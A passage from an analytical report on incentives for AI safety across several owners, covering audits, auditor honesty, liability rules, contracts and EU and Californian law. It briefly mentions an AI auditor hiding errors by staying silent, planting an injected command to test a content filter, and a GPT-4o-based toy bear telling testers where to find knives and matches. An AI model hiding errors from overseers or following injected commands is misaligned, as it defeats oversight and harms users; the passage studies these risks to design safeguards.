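An audit of the weakest owner benefits all the others, so each may wait for someone else to pay. After A and B pay C for its extra effort, A is 0.90 better off and B is 0.68 better off. Together they would gain from an audit programme that costs 1.20, but neither would pay for it alone.

Suppliers with several customers raise the same problem. Suppose three shops use one filter supplier, which saves 3 if it neglects its filter and loses 10 for each shop that leaves. An audit costs 2, and a shop that learns of the neglect avoids a loss of 8. The shops could audit separately and keep the results private, audit separately and share the results, or split the cost of a joint audit. If they share results or audit jointly, all three leave after a failed audit.

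| Arrangement | Chance of an audit | Average number of audits | Rate of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate audits, private results | 10% by each shop | 0.30 | 25% |
| Separate audits, shared results | 3.5% by each shop | 0.10 | 27% |
| Joint audit, shared cost | 10% by all three together | 0.10 | 8% |

When the shops share results, a failed audit costs the supplier 30 instead of 10, so a third as many audits will keep it indifferent between neglect and proper care. But neglect becomes slightly more common, because each shop hopes that another will do the checking. A joint audit removes this temptation, and the shops then weigh a cost of 2 against a combined benefit of 24. They continue to audit until neglect falls to one month in 12.

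Sharing has its own risks. A careful supplier would lose all three customers at once if an audit was mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues list similar problems for AI systems with several auditors, including free riding and false alarms that spread because the auditors influence each other. The threat to leave must also be credible, which requires another company that sells a comparable filter.

### Who audits the auditor

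In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known for leniency may get more work than an honest one. The clearest evidence on how to prevent this comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor took readings on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

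The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new auditing system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

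Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

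The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat checks, and without those checks an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the readings. The bonus alone was probably not enough. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 more than the least accurate. Auditors may also have done the work properly because they feared losing future work.

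The nearest equivalent for the appliance shop would be to choose the payment operator's auditor itself, pay a fee that covers the work, and have a second tester repeat one test in five. The comparison is imperfect because two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas two security testers may find different flaws even if both are honest and competent. The shop would have to allow for this before cutting a tester's pay.

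An AI auditor's work can also be rechecked. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a random share of the answers that the auditor did not flag to a separate judge, so that an auditor can't hide errors by staying silent. They also cite a result by David Rahman that occasional planted violations can keep a monitor honest. The shop could, for instance, plant a known injected command in its own traffic and see whether the content filter's operators report it.

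Counting the problems an auditor finds is a much weaker check. Suppose an auditor is responsible for 100 suppliers. If it audits 20% of them and half neglect their safeguards, it catches ten. If it audits 50% and only a fifth neglect them, it also catches ten. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only the number of offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring give the same number, the authority can get the agent to choose only the lowest. Larger expected penalties can then reduce deterrence, because they lower the highest level of monitoring the authority can obtain.

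### When the supplier controls what others can audit

So far the auditor has been able to examine anything, but an AI supplier often controls the logs, test results and access it would need. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model what happens when the customer also finds it expensive to switch suppliers.

The supplier moves first. It decides how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Customers buy only if the system meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as a set of required documents. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, there may be evidence of what went wrong, with probability

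1 − e^(−(t + m))

where t is the auditability that the supplier chose and m is the customer's monitoring. With evidence, a regulator can fine the supplier and the customer can recover part of its loss. The harder it is for the customer to switch, the less it recovers, because its threat to leave is empty.

The supplier always stops at the minimum standard, since going further would cost money and make fines more likely. A locked-in customer has less use for evidence and therefore monitors less. This makes fines rarer, so the supplier puts less effort into safety. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance, in which the supplier has all the required documents but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

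In their numerical example, harm has a probability of 0.60 if the supplier does nothing, and preventing all of it would be best.

| Setting | Customer's monitoring | Supplier's effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

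Easier switching removes about a quarter of the remaining harm. Independent audits remove the rest, and would remove all of it even if switching stayed hard. In the example, the supplier prevents all harm once its exposure to fines reaches 0.60 on the model's scale. The minimum standard alone provides 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18, so independent audits must add the other 0.42, however hard it is for the customer to switch.

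The customer in the last row doesn't monitor at all, because there is no harm left to find. This is efficient as long as the audits continue. If they stopped, the customer would have to rebuild its monitoring, which could take longer than the supplier needs to cut its effort. The model covers only a single round and leaves this out.

Larger fines make the system safer here, unlike in the inspection game, because the supplier commits to its effort first and the customer can see that effort but can't prove it. A shop that rents a closed model may not be able to see this much. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration, and they warn that an auditor who depends on the supplier would add little to the supplier's exposure. Auditors under the old system in Gujarat were dependent in this way.

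### The Kumma teddy bear

In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the toymaker FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual subjects. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, and FoloToy took the bear off sale and carried out its own safety review. Kumma later returned to sale with a different model.

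The model's safety training and any filter in the toy were, in principle, redundant safeguards, because a child hears a harmful reply only if the model produces it and the toy's software lets it through. But telling an adult where people usually keep matches is harmless, so there is little reason for a general-purpose model to refuse. FoloToy knew that the listener was probably a child, but the model had this information only if FoloToy's instructions made it clear. For replies of this kind, the toymaker's own safeguards may have been the only real protection.

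OpenAI's power to suspend a customer is also a safeguard, and it works against every kind of harmful reply at once. OpenAI used it only after an outsider had found the problem. PIRG could test the toy without either company's permission because it was on sale to the public, and neither company was paying PIRG. FoloToy, by contrast, was reviewing its own work. The review and the change of model came so close together that even a clean result in a later test would not show which had fixed the problem.

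## Liability, contracts and regulation across owners

An audit does little good unless a bad result has consequences for the owner, which can come from a court, a contract or a regulator. In a weakest-link system, these consequences help most when they give the owner of the weakest safeguard a reason to do more.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, an owner pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires.

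Strict liability works well in Varian's model when safety depends on the sum of the owners' efforts. If A, the owner with the lowest costs, has to pay B and C the 10 that each loses when harm occurs, A has 30 at stake instead of 10 and raises its effort from 2.30 to the optimal 3.40. B and C end up with 10 whether or not harm occurs, so they make no effort, and the optimum requires none from them.

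In a weakest-link system, the same rule makes the product less safe. Suppose C, whose safeguard is the weakest, has to compensate A and B. C would then be willing to put in 1.79 units, but A and B no longer care whether the product is safe and stop all effort. C's effort is then useless, so C stops too, and the chance of a safe outcome falls from 0.50 to zero.

Varian shows that a negligence rule can solve this problem. The court sets due care at the socially optimal effort, which is 1.32 in the example. An owner that meets this standard owes nothing, and one that falls short pays for the others' losses if harm occurs. If A and B meet the standard, C has these options:

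| C's effort | Chance of harm | C's expected payment to A and B | C keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 10.00 | −8.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.37 | 7.36 | −6.04 |
| 1.31 | 0.27 | 5.40 | −4.64 |
| 1.32 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.72 |

C therefore meets the standard, and so do A and B. The chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.73, as it did when A and B paid C for extra effort. This time C bears the cost and keeps 0.72, compared with 1.53 without liability.

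Varian notes that other equilibria can remain, and that a legal standard also helps by giving everyone the same level to aim for. In the example, the rule removes the low equilibria if careless owners fully compensate careful ones. Suppose all three owners are at 0.30 and their claims against each other cancel out. C keeps 1.09 if it stays there. If it moves up to 1.32, A and B must cover its loss whenever harm occurs, so it keeps 10 − 6.61 = 3.39.

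The threat can be small. C meets the standard as long as falling short would cost it an average of at least 1.76 when harm occurs, less than a tenth of the 20 that A and B lose. C would therefore comply even if a court could prove its lapse in only one case in ten.

Proof may still be hard to get. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* points out that a bad decision by an AI agent could come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight. The vendor, the data providers and the company that integrated the system could all be involved. If the payment operator kept no record of when it last updated its card rule, a court might never find out whether it met the standard.

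A court could also set the standard too high. If it required A's preferred effort of 2.30 from every owner, C would lose 2.51 by complying and would rather leave the product. If C had to stay, the three owners would keep a total of 8.58, less than the 9.45 they had with no liability. It is therefore risky to base due care for a small tool operator on the practice of the best-equipped developer, although a stricter standard might be justified if harm to customers is large.

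### Rewards that depend only on the outcome

Owners could try to avoid questions of proof by rewarding everyone according to whether the product stayed safe. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why this usually fails. Suppose the builder and the payment operator can each add 3 to their joint profit by making an effort that costs 2. If they split the profit equally, each gets back only 1.50 for its effort, so neither makes the effort. Each would need at least two-thirds of the profit to break even, but those shares would add up to more than the whole profit.

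Holmström's general result is that when a team's output rises smoothly with each member's effort and the members divide all of it among themselves, no division can lead everyone to make the best effort. An outsider can solve the problem by taking money away when the result is poor. For example, the builder and the operator could agree to keep 3 each if their profit reaches 6, and otherwise give all of it to a third party. Each then nets 1 by making the effort and nothing by skipping it.

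A strict weakest-link system is an exception, because one owner's extra effort is worthless unless the others match it. At the optimum in the example, one more unit on all three safeguards is worth 8 to the group and costs 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. A therefore needs only one-eighth of the total benefit, B two-eighths and C five-eighths, which add up to one.

To get there, A could promise to pay C 6.25 if the product stays safe, and B could promise to pay C 2.50 on the same condition. A would then have 3.75 at stake, B 7.50 and C 18.75, and each would be willing to put in exactly 1.32 units. To leave A and B no worse off than before, C would have to pay them fixed sums in advance, at least 2.88 to A and 0.76 to B. If C paid only these minimums, it would still gain 1.97.

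Unlike the conditional payments to C discussed earlier, this arrangement doesn't require anyone to measure effort. But C has to raise the money at the start, which a small supplier may be unable to do. The owners can still get stuck at a low level of effort because they doubt each other. The arrangement is also fragile, because each owner's share only just covers its part of the work. If A's cost rose from 1 to 1.5, A would cut its effort to 0.92 and the chance of a safe outcome would drop to 0.60.

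### When a voluntary scheme runs out of money

A more ambitious scheme would tax some owners and pay others. Ideally, the owners would make the optimal effort, join voluntarily, and cover the scheme's costs among themselves. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* proves that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee all three in every security problem. An owner that stays outside still benefits from the safety members produce, which limits what it will pay to join.

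One of the paper's two counterexamples is close to a weakest-link system. It has N identical owners and replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, which gets closer to the true minimum as a number ρ increases. An owner that leaves the scheme has the same total cost however many others there are. The cost of membership rises with N, because the optimal effort rises. The most that any owner will pay to join is

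c × (1 + (1/ρ) × ln(2^(1−ρ) / N))

where c is the cost per unit of effort. This becomes negative once N exceeds e^ρ × 2^(1−ρ), and from then on every member has to receive money that nobody is willing to provide.

The scheme runs a deficit once there are three owners if ρ = 1, ten if ρ = 5, and 44 if ρ = 10. This counterexample matters less the closer the system is to a true weakest link. It disappears for identical owners in a strict weakest-link system, because their best equilibrium is already optimal and they don't need a scheme.

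Owners with different costs can have the same problem even in a strict weakest-link system, as A, B and C did with their unstable three-way agreement. A law can avoid this problem because it doesn't need the owners' consent.

### A weak standard for the specialist alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that regulating only the company that adapts a model to a particular use, and not the one that develops it, can make the product less safe.

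In their model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer and the specialist then agree on how to share the revenue. The developer builds a model with safety level d, and the specialist raises it to a final level S. Revenue rises with S, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With equal shares and the simplest numbers,

developer's profit = S/2 − d²

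specialist's profit = S/2 − (S − d)²

If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. If regulation requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the current level, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the full 0.49. The specialist complies because it can still make a tiny profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

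The table shows what happens at other minimum levels if the equal split stays fixed.

| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
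| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety at the specialist's expense. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 case, the companies renegotiate their revenue shares once they know the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit, but the final safety level is still 0.49.

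They prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires whenever costs are quadratic, safety is the only quality that matters and both companies get part of the revenue. Such rules also backfired in simulations that added performance as a second quality. In one example with three specialists, a safety minimum imposed only on the specialists lowered safety in two of the three markets.

The last row of the table shows that both companies would be better off if the developer reached 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, but they can't rely on a promise to do so. Once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.50. A rule that binds both makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

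### A model without backfiring

Tsoy reaches a different conclusion. In the model of a language-model provider and several competing firms, a minimum standard for the firms never reduces total investment in safety, and the provider invests at least as much as it would without the standard.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler cost function in Laufer and colleagues' model and to its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer agrees on its share before it invests, so it can cut its effort and still collect that share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards. If a rule requires the firms to meet a higher standard, the provider's safety data save them more work, so they will pay more for access, and a provider that invested less would have less to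 sell them.

A minimum standard for the provider may do little to raise safety. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety data. If the provider supplies 30, each firm collects the other 70. If a regulator then makes the provider supply 50, each firm cuts its own collection to 50 and the total stays at 100. The rule raises safety only if it makes the provider supply more than the 100 units each firm already wanted.

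Strict rules also reduce profits in this model and may lead firms to give up the language model or the provider to leave the market. The difference between the two papers suggests that a regulator should find out whether the developer's income depends on how much safety work it saves its customers. It is not evidence that weak rules are harmless in practice, because Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks.

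### Minimum standards in a weakest-link system

In both models, the companies' efforts add up, so one company can leave work to another. This is impossible in a weakest-link system. If a rule makes C work harder, A has no reason to cut back, because A's reduced effort would then limit the safety of the whole system. The backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe therefore can't happen in this form.

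A rule for the wrong owner can still waste money. The table shows the best and worst equilibria in the example under different minimum efforts, assuming all three owners stay in the product.

| Minimum effort | Safety in the best equilibrium | Safety in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.32 for A | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.32 for A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.32 for C | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.60 for all three | 0.50 | 0.45 |
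| 1.32 for all three | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the owners already reach their best equilibrium, only a rule that binds C makes the product safer. A rule for A alone costs A another 0.63 without making the product any safer. Laws that apply only to the largest developers may have the same problem, because those developers' safeguards may not be the weakest in the products they supply.

Rules for the other owners can help when the problem is doubt about what they will do. If A and B both have to put in 1.32, C knows that its own safeguard will decide the outcome and chooses 0.69. A minimum of 0.60 for everyone has a similar effect. It is less than any of the three would choose in the best equilibrium, but it prevents them from getting stuck at 0.30.

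The rule can't be so strict that C withdraws. At an effort of 1.32, C keeps 0.72, but above about 1.59 it would make a loss and do better to leave. D would make a loss at a much lower effort. With four owners, the optimal effort is 0.92, and D would lose 1.33 at that level. A regulator that imposed it would drive D out unless the others paid D to stay. D's exit may be acceptable, since the other three are safer without it, but they would lose whatever business D's tool brought in.

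### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with supply chains mainly in Article 25, which concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but if the builder adapted it to rank job applicants, the builder would take on all of a provider's duties.

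The company that supplied the original system would then no longer legally be its provider. It would still have to hand over technical documentation, tell the builder about known limitations and failures, and give the builder enough access to test the system. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights. The main weakness for this report's questions is that the agreement covers what a supplier must share but not how much effort it must put into its safeguard. A provider might therefore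 learn that a supplier's filter is poor but have no power to improve it.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the part of the Act that contains it (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

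A talking toy like Kumma would not automatically count as high-risk even then, because building a chatbot into a regulated product does not by itself make the chatbot a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these amendments, an AI system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

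Developers of general-purpose models already have their own duties. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required them to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell builders what the model can and can't do, although developers of many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Since the same date, people who use a chatbot such as the refund assistant have had a right to know they are dealing with AI.

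The Act's closest equivalent to Varian's negligence rule is a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the recitals, it covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if their provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. These measures, which include safety training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, but they must also be reasonable for the particular system, including the way the provider releases it. This leaves room to expect different measures from a company that hosts its model and one that publishes the weights. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such material. The maximum fine for prohibited practices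 is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer an injury, damage to their property or a loss of private data can claim compensation from the maker of the product or, in many cases, of a defective component. The directive wouldn't help the appliance shop recover money lost to refund fraud, because only individuals can claim and purely financial losses don't count.

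This kind of strict liability avoids the problem in Varian's example, because the compensation goes to customers and doesn't insure the other owners. But its effect on safety depends on who pays in the end. Suppose harm costs customers 9 in addition to what A, B and C lose. If A pays the whole 9, C's effort stays at 0.69 and the chance of a safe outcome stays at 0.50. If each owner pays 3, C raises its effort to 0.96 and the chance rises to 0.62. If C pays it all, the chance could reach 0.74, but C would lose about 1.7 and would do better to withdraw.

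Under the directive, an injured person can claim the full amount from any liable maker, who can then seek a contribution from the others. But a manufacturer may agree by contract not to seek a contribution from a small company that supplied defective software. This protects start-ups from ruin, but it may also remove the incentive for the owner of the weakest safeguard to improve it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state. The biggest must also publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks.

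| Rule | Owners it reaches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer | Documentation and information for builders |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Provider of a high-risk system, and its suppliers through contracts | Shared information, access and assistance |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | Provider of the system, and any deployer that uses it for this purpose | Reasonable and adequate safeguards from the provider, no such use by the deployer |
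| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Compensation for individuals |
| California's frontier AI act | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports from all of them, and a published framework from the largest |

None of these rules requires a minimum effort from the filter supplier or the payment operator in an ordinary shopping assistant. The operator may have duties under payment law, but lawmakers did not write those with prompt injection in mind. Developers have the most duties under these rules, but *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability even for them.

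### Contracts when the supplier doesn't own the model

Owners can try to fill gaps in the law by contract. Companies that sell AI agents often refuse to make promises about a model because it belongs to somebody else. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, compares this with the early years of cloud computing. Suppliers argued that a failure at a large cloud host was like a power cut and not their fault. Their customers replied that the supplier had chosen the host, built its product around it and charged for the whole service. In time, suppliers accepted more responsibility and covered the risk through backup systems, insurance or higher prices.

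According to the article, a cloud failure usually made a service unavailable or insecure, and engineers found ways to limit both problems, but a change to an AI model can leave the service running and alter its decisions. An agent that handles complaints might start issuing refunds it would previously have refused, and the company that sells the agent may find out no sooner than anyone else.

For this reason, the article recommends that customers ask for promises about things the supplier controls. The supplier of the refund assistant can't guarantee that every decision will be right, but it can agree on which systems the assistant may use, how much it may refund without approval, and who maintains each limit. It can also promise to give notice when the model changes, to test the new version, and to let the shop suspend refunds in the meantime. If the assistant goes beyond the agreed limits,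 the shop has a claim unless the shop's own instructions caused the problem.

These terms make a negligence standard easier to apply by turning a vague duty of care into something a court can check. Other common terms weaken that standard. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that most technology contracts exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer has paid. Foley & Lardner add that a waiver of indirect losses may rule out the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause.

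In the example, C meets the due-care standard of 1.32 only if it faces a payment of at least 1.76. If its contract limits its liability to a fee of 1, C does better to put in 0.79 units and accept the risk of paying, which lowers the chance of a safe outcome from 0.73 to 0.55. A cap of 2 would keep C at the standard, even though it covers only a tenth of the others' losses. Customers who can't get a supplier to accept unlimited liability may therefore still gain a lot from a somewhat higher cap.

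Suppose the builder, B, promises to pay a customer 10 if harm occurs, whoever caused it. C's incentives don't change, so C still puts in 0.69. But B would now gain 3.41 if all three owners moved up to 1.32, compared with 1.08 before, so it has much more reason to pay C for the extra work or to replace C with a supplier whose costs are lower. This may be the best argument for holding a builder responsible for its suppliers, but it works only if the builder has some choice of supplier. A small builder has little influence over a large model developer that offers everyone the same terms.

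The customer could also seek rights directly from the model developer, such as access for audits. The Mondaq article suggests this for important systems but warns that it may not be feasible. An appliance shop probably couldn't get such rights.

### Shared liability among developers

A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman therefore proposes shared residual liability for the companies that develop the most advanced models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest.

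The idea comes from American insurance, where state guaranty associations make the remaining insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each AI company's share would depend on its risk, perhaps calculated from its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman argues that companies would then monitor their rivals, share safety methods and perhaps set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. They might also act faster than regulators, who know less about the technology. The proposal could work alongside ordinary insurance, which would pay first.

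Friedman accepts that the scheme could not eliminate catastrophic risk or solve every coordination problem. It also doesn't directly change what a careless company pays. Suppose each of five developers can pay at most 20, and one causes damage of 60. That company pays 20 with or without the scheme, and under the scheme the other four pay 10 each. The careless company becomes more careful only if the others find a way to pressure it.

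They may also leave the monitoring to each other, just as owners with a common supplier may each wait for someone else to pay for an audit. A joint insurance fund could solve this by charging all its members for inspections. But the fund would need access to each company's unreleased models and safety records, which rivals have good reason to keep from each other. Competition authorities might also object to some forms of cooperation.

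The formula could also weaken incentives. Computing power and revenue are easy to measure, but neither falls when a company improves its safeguards, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would pay the same share as before. To reward better safeguards, the fund would have to base part of the charge on audits, which would bring the problems of choosing and paying auditors. In a very large catastrophe, the whole industry might be unable to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars.

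The scheme also has limited reach for products with several owners. It would make rival developers share liability, though they usually work on different products, and would leave out the filter suppliers, builders and tool operators who share a product with them. If a catastrophe began with a tool operator's neglected access control, the developers might have to pay for it, depending on who was originally held at fault. If so, they would have a reason to check the tools their models can use. If only the operator were held at fault, shared liability would not improve that safeguard.
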